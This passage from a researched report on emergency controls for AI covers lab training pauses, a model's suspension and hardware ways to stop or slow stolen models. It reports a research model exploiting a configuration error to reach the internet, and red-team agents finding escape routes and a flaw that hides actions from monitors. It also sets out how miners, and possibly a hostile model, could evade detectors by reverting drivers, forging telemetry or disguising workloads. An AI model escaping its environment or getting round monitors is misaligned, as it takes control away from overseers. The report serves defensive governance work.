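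OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the attack and worries about an upcoming model, Astra. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The same post describes a faster procedure for the future. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both periods ran in full, the model could run for an hour and, at 12 milliseconds a token, generate 300,000 tokens across an agent's successive replies, whereas cancelling the request would take one step.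 The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it checks.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped work again in September, more broadly than in July, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, describes a halt to all training, evaluation and tool-using inference on those models, starting on 20 September.

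The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models on October 1". The word "internal" suggests that customers could use OpenAI's released models throughout the pause. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. By then it had tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

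During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, but OpenAI reported no easy way to do this while also hiding their activity from its monitors. However, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw earlier in the year that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, in which case no alert would have reached the people who could stop them. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

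### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI chose to stop its own research, but the government suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after its launch. According to Lieu's press release, the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because of their hacking capabilities. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so it is an indirect way to stop a company from serving a model.

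The press release makes the case for a new law and omits how long the suspension lasted and which services Anthropic kept running, so it is poor evidence about collateral loss. Withdrawing a model generally takes it away from every customer, including those using it to summarise documents, but the provider's other models and unrelated jobs on its GPUs can continue.

The published text casts doubt on the claim by Lieu's office that the bill would remedy this case as well as the Hugging Face attack. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident had occurred, and a model's ability to hack is not in itself a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act would better support suspending a model for what it might do, provided the risk was imminent and large enough.

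### Copies the provider does not control

Every method in this section depends on the provider controlling the servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through the developer's gateway. Withdrawing the model then stops only the developer's own service. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary consider how companies make their weights available when updating the Act's definitions, but an order to a developer would not stop copies running on other people's GPUs.

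Even a closed model may be served through more than one gateway. A developer that sells access through another company's cloud needs that company to stop the model there too, and a customer with a private installation may have to stop its own copy. The developer should at least know where these copies are.

A developer may not know that a copy of its model has been stolen. The thief, or the model itself, could run the weights under another name on rented machines, where the developer can't cancel requests, suspend accounts or close replicas. The owner of those machines could still end the process, but would first have to discover that one of the many jobs on its GPUs was the stolen copy.

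## NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

A GPU that could recognise by itself what kind of work it was running might slow a stolen model even if the machine's owner didn't know the model was there. From February 2021 to October 2022, many of NVIDIA's gaming cards had a similar feature, a limiter that slowed Ethereum mining and was supposed to leave all other work at full speed.

NVIDIA introduced the limiter during a shortage of gaming cards. The price of Ethereum had risen sharply, and miners were buying the cards faster than NVIDIA could supply them. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced the limiter for the new GeForce RTX 3060, along with a separate line of mining processors that had no display outputs. The stated aim was to get gaming cards to gamers. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) points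 to commercial motives as well. The mining processors sold for higher prices, and miners could not resell them as cheap gaming cards if mining collapsed.

### What the limiter detected

Ethereum miners competed to find a number that, combined with data from a new block of transactions, produced a result below a set target. The only way to find one was to keep guessing. Each guess required the GPU to run a fixed calculation called a hash, and miners measured a card's speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

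The hash was designed to depend on memory. For each guess, the GPU made 64 reads of 128 bytes each, from unpredictable places in a table of more than 4 GB. This gives a simple ceiling on speed:

maximum hash rate = memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

The RTX 3060 can fetch 360 billion bytes a second, so its ceiling is about 44 MH/s.

Wuebbling wrote that the driver would "detect specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. NVIDIA did not say which attributes. Smith thought mining was fairly easy to detect because it is limited by memory bandwidth and consists almost entirely of random reads, unlike games and most other computing work.

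The driver also checked the width of the card's PCIe link, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). Mining sends little data to the host, so miners often attached many cards to one computer through narrow links, which a gamer would have no reason to do.

### How the driver, firmware and chip checked one another

A limit in the driver alone would be easy to remove, because a computer's owner chooses which driver to install. NVIDIA therefore used a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that the company first claimed nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then narrowed the claim to "end users".

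NVIDIA did not publish the details of the handshake, but Smith reports that it relied on signature checks. The company signed its drivers and firmware, so editing the limiter out of a driver would invalidate the signature, and the card would reject the driver.

NVIDIA's limiter was a control that the owner could not switch off, which is what the company objected to in 2025 when it rejected kill switches. But the limiter was much milder than a kill switch, because it only halved the speed of one activity, mining, and nobody could trigger it remotely.

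### Measured effect

Tests at the launch on 25 February 2021 confirmed the cut. Sandhu (2021), in *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB*, measured 22 MH/s, exactly half the calculated ceiling, and Legit Reviews' *EVGA GeForce RTX 3060 Black Video Card Review* found about the same. HotHardware's *No, NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Limiter Hasn't Been Hacked* reported a smaller reduction of roughly 38% in a test before the launch.

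The table compares the ceiling with measurements for two cards. The unlimited figures come from owners who later ran drivers without the limit. Some of these figures exceed the ceiling, probably because miners often raise memory clock speeds.

| Card | Calculated ceiling | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 44 MH/s | 20–25 MH/s | 45–50 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 111 MH/s | About 60 MH/s | 112 MH/s |

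The limiter seems not to have slowed other work. Shilov's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti* describes a test by the Chinese site Expreview in which a later version of the RTX 3060 ran games as fast as the original. The mining limit took effect immediately on the later version but took some time on the original. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything but Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060, and NVIDIA said that it did not affect gaming or other computing.

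These results are encouraging, but each test ran one program at a time, so they don't show whether the limiter would also have slowed a fluid simulation running beside a miner. The limiter could distinguish mining from gaming, but it might have slowed the whole card once it detected mining.

The limiter also missed a good deal of mining because it detected only one algorithm and could not identify the purpose of a workload. The day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock* reported that a YouTuber had mined other cryptocurrencies on the card at full power.

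### The accidental driver

NVIDIA itself caused the limiter's first serious failure by mistake. In March 2021, less than three weeks after the launch, the company released driver 470.05 to developers and to people testing early versions of Windows. Two German technology sites found that it let the RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at full speed. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

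NVIDIA could no longer stop miners from using the driver that lacked the limit. Smith points out that the card accepted the driver because it carried a genuine NVIDIA signature, and that the driver had no expiry date. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limit, so this was the first version miners could fall back on, and Notebookcheck reported that it was still freely available to download. The damage was only partial, because the PCIe check still worked and the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux.

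A signature proves who made a driver, but not that the driver does what its maker intended. The same weakness would affect a data centre that accepted only signed drivers to stop a hostile model from installing its own. The model could still install any faulty driver that the manufacturer had ever signed.

### A new version for new cards

In May 2021 NVIDIA began making a revised RTX 3060 and extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter would not apply to cards people had already bought. NVIDIA left the most expensive model, the RTX 3090, without the limiter because it considered that card less attractive to miners.

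The new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, which was 466.71 for the three LHR models. This works like the rising licence numbers in Petrie's firmware scheme, which stop an owner from reusing an old licence. The minimum alone would not have excluded the March driver, whose version number, 470.05, is higher. Shilov reports that the limiter also relied on the GPU's ID. Drivers normally support only the IDs they list, so the March driver probably couldn't run the new cards at all.

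### Workarounds and the full unlock

Within about three months, miners found a partial workaround that left the limiter in place. In August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards from 50% to about 70% of their full Ethereum mining speed, according to TechRadar's *Cryptominers keep hacking away at Nvidia's mining limiter, now get 70% efficiency*.

NVIDIA responded with new drivers. By February 2022, an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed had fallen back to around 60 MH/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*. The utility in the headline promised a complete unlock but turned out to be malware.

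Later that month, a criminal group called Lapsus$ said it had broken into NVIDIA's network and stolen more than a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. It demanded that NVIDIA remove the limiter instead of demanding the usual ransom, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). On 1 March it also demanded that NVIDIA make its drivers open source. The group claimed to be selling a way around the limiter, though TechSpot said it might be bluffing.

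In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could mine at full speed on most LHR cards, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. NiceHash soon reached 90% of full speed on two newer cards that had a third version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

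Another NVIDIA driver restored the limit about a week later, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that serious miners would keep the previous driver. The new driver's improvements were for games, so people who only mined lost nothing by not updating.

### After Ethereum gave up mining

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system in which people who hold the currency validate transactions. This ended Ethereum mining, which the limiter was designed to slow. On 13 October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs in the Latest Driver* (2022) reported that driver 522.25 had removed the limit, though the release notes did not mention it.

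PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the limiter's removal by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. An RTX 3080 Ti mined at 75 MH/s on an older driver and more than 103 MH/s on the new one. The older driver was cutting the speed by only about 27%, possibly because the mining software was already avoiding part of the limit.

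It is hard to say whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. On its earnings call for the second quarter of fiscal 2022, NVIDIA said that over 80% of its current-generation GeForce shipments had the limit. Its mining processors brought in $266 million that quarter, against an expected $400 million, and it attributed the shortfall to mining becoming less profitable. If the limiter was pushing miners towards those processors, falling mining profits more than offset the effect. Two quarters later, NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* still described "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

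Even a perfect limiter might not have kept miners away. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could make about $5 a day in profit, so at its list price of $329 it would pay for itself in 66 days. At half speed that would take at least 132 days, which might still have been a worthwhile investment. NVIDIA only needed to make its cards less attractive to miners than the alternatives, whereas an operator facing a dangerous model would usually need to do more than make it less attractive to run.

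### Why AI is harder to recognise

Mining was close to an ideal target for a limiter. Miners could not disguise their work by changing the calculation, because the Ethereum network accepted only results from the standard algorithm. NVIDIA could study that algorithm once and expect every Ethereum miner to run it.

Language models have no single required calculation. Inference consists largely of matrix arithmetic, which many scientific programs also use, and an operator can change the number format, the batch size or the software that arranges the work while still using the model for the same purpose. Memory use is not a reliable sign either, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates tokens, and it also limits many fluid simulations. A limiter for AI would need some other signal, such as a pattern in power draw, and it would have to keep working when a model's developers,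 or the model itself, changed the software.

An algorithm would also be a less reliable sign of purpose in AI than in mining. The mining limiter slowed Ethereum Classic because it resembled Ethereum, but did not slow other currencies that miners used for the same purpose. A limiter that recognised language models would similarly slow a harmless translation service and miss a dangerous system with an unfamiliar design.

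An emergency mechanism can avoid this problem if an operator who already knows which process is dangerous sends the order to stop it. NVIDIA's limiter had to detect and slow mining without outside help because miners wouldn't report themselves. A mechanism that responds only to authenticated orders is also harder to study. Anyone who bought an LHR card could run different programs and see what triggered the limit, but an attacker would get no such feedback from this mechanism.

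### Whose side the owner is on

The other big difference is that the miners restricted by the limiter wanted to defeat it. They owned the cards, controlled the computers and could take as long as they liked. A single workaround could also reach every miner through a software update.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It warns that commercial chip security generally isn't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Miners were openly trying to defeat the limiter, so its failure is relevant to a smuggled chip or an uncooperative owner. The failure is less relevant to a data centre whose operator wants to stop the model, because that operator would willingly install the latest driver, which removes the weakness that miners exploited in May 2022.

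A limiter that takes months to defeat could be good enough for an emergency that lasts an hour, provided nobody has found a flaw beforehand.

But a model that controls the host can choose the driver, just as a miner could. CNAS proposes a security module on the chip that would prevent the chip from running without up-to-date firmware and software. This would stop a model from going back to a flawed driver, and would have stopped miners from keeping one. However, replacing an NVIDIA driver normally means ending every program that is using the GPU. Fixing a flaw during the emergency would therefore stop the simulation along with the model, so the operator would need to have installed the fix in advance.

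Putting the limit in hardware, as Ma, Forzani and colleagues propose for the memory system, would mean that enforcement no longer depends on the driver. A hostile owner could still attack the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

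## Telling AI work from other work by its power draw

To stop a stolen language model on a rented machine and spare the other jobs, the machine's owner needs a way to recognise AI work from outside, because the owner can't expect a thief to label the model honestly. AI programs vary widely, which makes them harder to detect than the one fixed algorithm that NVIDIA's mining limiter looked for. But a GPU draws more current when its cores are busy than when they wait for memory, so each program leaves a pattern in the power draw. The owner can record that pattern without trusting any software on the machine.

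### A current probe on one H200

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested how much this pattern reveals. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200. The probe records fluctuations in the current but not its average. They sampled its output about 10 million times a second and saved the data in five-second segments.

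They recorded 930 of these traces, each covering one workload running in a loop. For each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they recorded ten traces of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle GPU.

Training stands out because it repeats a three-step cycle. The model processes some data (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to its errors (the backward pass), and then adjusts the weights (the optimiser update). Memory bandwidth limits the update, so the current drops briefly during that step. Inference has only the forward pass.

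The classifier reduces each trace to 30 numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how often the current rises and falls. None of them depends on the overall strength of the signal. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, first classifies the workload as AI or not. If the result is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the classifier's accuracy on undisguised work by testing it on language models they had left out when fitting it.

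Almost all the signal was below 20,000 cycles a second. When the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, the classifier still labelled 94.6% of traces correctly, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

### Accuracy and the errors behind it

At the full sampling rate the classifier's accuracy, the share of traces it labelled correctly, was 97%. Labelling everything "training" would have scored 55%, because more than half of the traces were training. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight. For each class:

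F1 = 2 × traces correctly given the label ÷ (traces in the class + traces given the label)

The macro average is the mean of the three F1 scores. It was 0.955, where 1 would be perfect.

For a shutdown, the most important error is labelling non-AI work as AI, because that would stop the fluid simulation. The accuracy and macro F1 don't determine how often this error occurs. An accuracy of 96.6%, the unrounded figure, means about 32 wrong labels. If all 32 were inference traces labelled as training, the macro F1 would be 0.955 and the classifier would have made no mistakes on non-AI work. The macro F1 would be the same if all 32 were non-AI traces, with 20 labelled as inference and 12 as training, but the classifier would then have labelled 13% of the non-AI traces as AI.

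It is also uncertain how well the result would carry over to a real simulation. Most of the non-AI workloads were single operations, such as sorting or a Fourier transform, whereas a fluid solver combines many operations and exchanges data with the host. But the non-AI set also included matrix multiplication and other operations that language models use, so the set should be harder to distinguish from AI work than a typical simulation would be.

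In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reanalysed the same traces at a lower sampling rate with 25 features and reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.891. The classes are still clearly distinguishable, but the exact score depends on the signal processing.

### The GPU's own readings

A GPU already reports some of this information through software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Taking each reading once a second did not measurably slow the workload.

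The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The non-AI runs included whole applications, such as rendering, cryptocurrency mining and particle simulations, which made the test more realistic in this respect than the H200 study. A random forest distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it raised a false alarm on 3.06% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. When the researchers fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it correctly labelled over 99% of the undisguised work.

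The classifier had to use changes in the readings over time. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 non-training configurations and found that 101 had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training. A rule based on the roofline formula alone would have mistaken those 101 for training.

These figures address a narrower question than the operator's, because the researchers put the language-model server and the simulation in the same category, "not training". The 98.2% figure is therefore little evidence of how reliably the classifier could find the server. The researchers also did not test a server handling many users at once.

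NVML readings are easy to forge if the adversary controls the host. The GPU measures its own power, but the reading passes through the driver, a software library and the operating system before it reaches the monitor. A program with enough privileges can replace it along the way with a plausible invented value or a reading recorded earlier from a harmless job. Improving the classifier would not help, because its input would be false.

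Rahman and Tajdari list three protections needed against an adversary who runs the hardware. The monitor must read the values through a path the adversary cannot alter. The GPU must sign them, with a nonce to prevent replay. The machine must check at startup that nobody has changed the monitoring program. In the meantime, an outside meter could provide a partial check. On an ordinary desktop computer, the researchers found that power at the wall socket rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt NVML reported, so crude forgeries of the power reading would probably show up as a mismatch.

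Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that switches to external sensors because an evader could spoof the telemetry. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's doesn't rely on the host's software, but somebody has to install one on every GPU and protect it from tampering.

### Timing how busy a GPU is

An investigator without physical access could instead give the GPU a task and time the answer, since a busy GPU takes longer to respond. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) introduces four such probes for cases where neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. Three of them load different parts of the processor. One uses memory-heavy hashing, another uses a long chain of calculations that the GPU must do in order, and the third uses large matrix multiplications.

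The fourth probe tests memory. The investigator fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If another program has pushed some of the data out to the host, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. With 60 GB of data and an H100, the calculation took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was on the host than when it was in GPU memory.

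Unusually, this study measures what happens when jobs run together. On a small T4 GPU, the hashing puzzle took longer beside a 7-billion-parameter model than beside a 1.1-billion-parameter one, and the longest answers came with the larger model. On the H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit in memory beside the test data, so the memory probe slowed visibly.

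But the probes measure competition for the GPU, and a simulation competes for it too. A solver with a large enough grid would push out the test data, as a large model does. The matrix puzzle comes closest to being specific to AI because it uses the tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues ran language models beside their probes but did not measure false-alarm rates, so their results do not show that even this probe could distinguish a model from a simulation.

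The probes also cause some collateral loss before any workload is shut down. The three puzzles run continuously, use extra power and slow the language model running beside them, so they would presumably slow a simulation too. The memory probe hardly affects speed because it runs only at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it takes up 60 GB, which would leave 36 GB on a 96 GB H100 for the server and the simulation together.

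### Two jobs behind one probe

A more basic problem is that the current probe measures the whole card, so it can't separate jobs that share a GPU. Under MPS or MIG, the server and the simulation run at the same time, and the probe records their combined current. The NVML readings that Rahman and Tajdari used also describe the whole GPU.

Under time-slicing, the jobs take turns, and an operator could in principle match each stretch of the trace to the job that was running, but this would require the driver's record of which job ran when. That record comes from the host, so an operator who used the probe to avoid trusting the host would have to trust it anyway.

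Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was trained on traces of single workloads and gives each trace one label. One label can't fully describe a card running a server beside a simulation. If the label is "inference", the operator learns that there is probably a model on the card but not which process it is. If the label is "non-AI", the simulation may have hidden the model without anyone intending it. The combined power draw may also differ from the sum of the two jobs' usual patterns, because jobs that share a GPU slow each other down and compete for power within its limit.

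Kimpson provides the closest test. Using the same type of GPU and probe, he ran training and inference of a 168-million-parameter language model as two processes that took turns on the GPU. He applied a classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary traces. In two runs, he paused one process at times to control its share of the GPU, and the classifier detected training in every window. In a third run, both processes ran freely, and the classifier detected training in no window.

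A new version of the classifier, with disguised training added to its examples, detected training in all three runs but also labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. Differences in equipment and model size may explain part of these failures, but an operator could not have known in advance which version would fail on which job.

Both jobs in Kimpson's study were AI workloads. Neither that study nor the others tested a model server and a simulation as separate jobs on one GPU, which is the case that matters most for selective shutdown.

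An operator might find the AI process by suspending the jobs one at a time, for example with the Ghost driver, and checking whether the AI pattern disappears. Suspending the simulation by mistake would delay it by only a few seconds. However, the method would again rely on the driver, and a hostile model could change its behaviour when the other job was suspended.

Moving the meter further from the GPU makes the mixing worse. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one meter for a whole data centre. Large training runs repeat their cycle about once a second on many GPUs at the same time. The simulated meter used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of observations without a large run. A non-AI load with a similar cycle also sets it off. An inspector could use a meter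 like this to learn that somebody in the building is probably training a large model, but an operator could not use it to work out which GPU to stop. This method also would not detect inference, which has no steady rhythm.

### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson also tried a monitor that learns to recognize permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else. The operator first declares the permitted workloads, and an inspector records the current while they run.

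The monitor learned from recordings of decode, prefill and an idle GPU, and then flagged every window in which training shared the card with inference. In a separate test, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But most of that time was idle, and only about half an hour was decode.

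This approach doesn't need examples of every forbidden workload, but it does need a recording of every permitted one. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prefill. Recordings from a single day were also not enough. In a smaller check, a monitor using a few minutes of decode as its reference flagged 29% of decode on other days.

The engineering team on the shared H100 would have to declare its solver, and probably also the solver and server running together, since their combined pattern could differ from either one alone. An undeclared simulation would set off the monitor almost constantly. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. He regards this as correct, because an alarm means only that the work does not match the declaration.

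A bad recording can also make the monitor miss training without warning. If somebody trains a model while the inspector is recording permitted work, the monitor may learn to treat training as permitted. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and testing the monitor with known examples of training.

The declaration offers little protection if the declared model is the dangerous one. A server that starts helping an attacker still runs prefill and decode, so the change would not trigger the monitor's alarm.

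### Hidden inference

Classifiers that had not seen a particular disguise usually still caught over 90% of the hidden training, but for the hardest disguises the rate fell to 43% with telemetry and to 48–88% with the current probe. An additional rule raised the current probe's rate to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference, but the model in the example is already doing inference. To escape a detector of AI work, its server would have to resemble one running a simulation or some other non-AI job, which their study did not test. Disguising training made it 28% to 69% slower for the four models whose slowdown they report, but these figures don't show how much a disguise would slow inference.

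The classifiers need more testing even on undisguised inference. In the H200 study, "inference" meant processing 512-token sequences all at once, as in prefill, and the models generated no text. A chatbot spends much of its time generating text, a phase called decode, which uses the GPU very differently. When Kimpson applied the classifiers fitted to those traces to his own recordings of decode, they never labeled it as training. An operator also needs to know whether they recognized decode as AI work, and this result doesn't show that, because a classifier that labeled decode as non-AI work would get the same score.

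Detection also depends on how much the adversary knows about the detector. Rahman and Tajdari found the lowest detection rates when the adversary could examine an earlier version of the classifier, which they describe as a "disaster scenario for governance". *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that inspectors should expect this because rival states would accept a detector only if both could examine it, so the adversary would receive a copy under the agreement. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret. An operator monitoring its own data centre has an easier task because it can keep the classifier private, provided that the model cannot access the machine where the classifier is stored.

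The post also questions how much the slowdown from disguising a model would deter people. A company might give up if hiding a model made it three times as slow, but somebody preparing a catastrophic attack might accept the delay.

### Harmless and dangerous inference

Even if a future classifier could recognise inference perfectly on a shared GPU, it would not detect whether the inference was dangerous. A model performs the same kinds of matrix arithmetic whether it is translating a letter or writing an attack on a hospital's computers. The difference is in the meaning of the tokens, which the power classifiers do not analyse.

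Rahman and Tajdari consider this an advantage, because a cloud company can monitor its customers without seeing their weights or data. It may be enough to enforce rules about training, since an agreement can forbid all large training runs on certain machines, and an inspector then only has to establish that training is happening. It is probably not enough for rules about inference, because few people would want to forbid all inference.

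Physical signals can sometimes reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure of neural networks and others that reconstructed users' text from the way some models route tokens between their internal parts. A monitor might one day use similar methods to recognise a particular stolen model, which would be much more useful for a selective shutdown than recognising AI in general. But a monitor that could read users' text would not offer the privacy that makes power measurements attractive, and it would still need a way to judge whether the text was dangerous.

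### False alarms across a fleet

This example uses invented job counts. A company has 10,000 GPUs with one job on each. Five of the jobs run dangerous language models, 3,995 are harmless AI jobs and 6,000 are not AI.

First, imagine a detector that recognises dangerous jobs as well as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognises training. It catches 98.9% of them and raises a false alarm on 3.06% of the rest:

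harmless jobs stopped = 9,995 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

The detector would probably catch all five dangerous models, but only 1.6% of the jobs it stopped would be dangerous. In the researchers' data, 97.4% of alarms were correct. The difference comes from the base rate, since training made up more than half of their runs, while only one in 2,000 jobs here is dangerous. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

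No such detector of dangerous jobs exists. The power classifiers can at best recognise AI, so the table also shows what would happen if the company stopped every job that looked like AI. This scenario assumes that the AI detector catches every AI job and misclassifies only some of the 6,000 others. The 13% is the upper end of the range for the H200 study.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless jobs stopped by a detector of danger | Harmless jobs stopped by a detector of AI |
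|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1,299 | 4,775 |
| 3.06% | 306 | 4,179 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4,001 |
| 0% | 0 | 3,995 |

A better classifier greatly reduces the losses in the middle column but barely changes those in the right column. Even a classifier that identified AI jobs perfectly would stop 799 harmless AI jobs for each dangerous one.

Sharing GPUs increases the number of harmless jobs stopped if the company can only switch off whole chips. Suppose each GPU also runs a second, harmless job. If the danger detector has a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the company would switch off about 311 GPUs and stop 617 harmless jobs instead of 306.

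These figures count a single check of each GPU. A monitor that runs all day has many more chances to be wrong, so Kimpson's raises an alarm only when three of five successive windows look suspicious. It still raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. After a power alarm, an operator could likewise check other evidence, such as the server's logs, before stopping anything. In the illustration, investigating all 311 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 52 hours of staff time. Suspending the flagged jobs in the meantime would contain the dangerous models sooner but would also delay 306 harmless jobs. If the operator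 already knows which GPU the model is on, a throttle that needs no classifier would avoid these false alarms.

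## Slowing language models by cutting memory resources

If an operator knows that the language model is on the H100 but can't trust the host to stop it, another option is to restrict a part of the chip that the model needs more than the fluid simulation does. In an early web essay, Haiyue Ma, a computer engineer at Princeton University, proposed an emergency hardware control that would interfere with dangerous AI programs and hardly affect anything else on the same GPU. Ma chose memory bandwidth as the resource that limits AI but not other work. According to the essay, scientific computing depended mostly on the number of computing units, and ray tracing on the cache.

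Those categories are oversimplified, because memory bandwidth also limits the speed of many fluid simulations and did the same for Ethereum mining. Cutting it would therefore slow some of the programs that Ma wanted to spare.

Ma and Forzani, working with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, revised the choice of what to cut in July 2026 after simulating ten kinds of cut. Narrowing the connection to DRAM to an eighth of its width cut prefill speed by 34% and decode speed by 51%. Two changes to the L2 cache each slowed one phase much more. Shrinking the cache cut prefill speed by 80% and decode speed by 3%, while delaying requests to it cut prefill speed by 3% and decode speed by 80%. The researchers chose four throttles, three in the L2 cache and one in the cores' shared memory, and did not throttle DRAM.

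### The simulated A100

Nobody has built these throttles into a commercial GPU. The researchers modelled an A100 in Accel-Sim, which simulates a GPU one clock cycle at a time. Most of their results come from simulating two matrix multiplications, a type of operation that takes up most of a language model's running time. One represents prefill and processes 4,096 tokens at once, and the other represents decode and processes 128, one new token for each of 128 requests.

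Speed here means 1 divided by running time, so a kernel that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long. The kernels came from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of highly tuned matrix code. This makes the test fairer, because a badly written kernel might have slowed down for reasons a real server would avoid.

To estimate the effect on whole models, the researchers simulated the five main kernels in the shapes that DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B use, and added the running times. The totals followed the same pattern as the two multiplications, but they left out smaller operations and the gaps between kernels. The researchers did not simulate a server answering requests.

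Cutting memory resources could slow prefill by 80%, even though computation is normally the main limit on prefill. Computation is the main limit only while the on-chip memory keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data, and a deep enough cut makes that memory the bottleneck.

### How the four throttles work

The L2 cache stores data in small blocks called lines. Each memory address belongs to one set in the cache, and each set has 16 slots, called ways, that hold one line each. To shrink the cache, the chip stops putting new lines into some of the ways. At the most restrictive setting, it uses only 2 of the 16, which reduces an A100's 40 MB cache to 5 MB.

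Reducing the available L2 cache space slows prefill because many cores reuse the same data from the cache. With less space, the cache discards data before the cores have finished with it, and the GPU has to fetch it from DRAM again. The reduction barely affects decode, which keeps much less reusable data in the cache.

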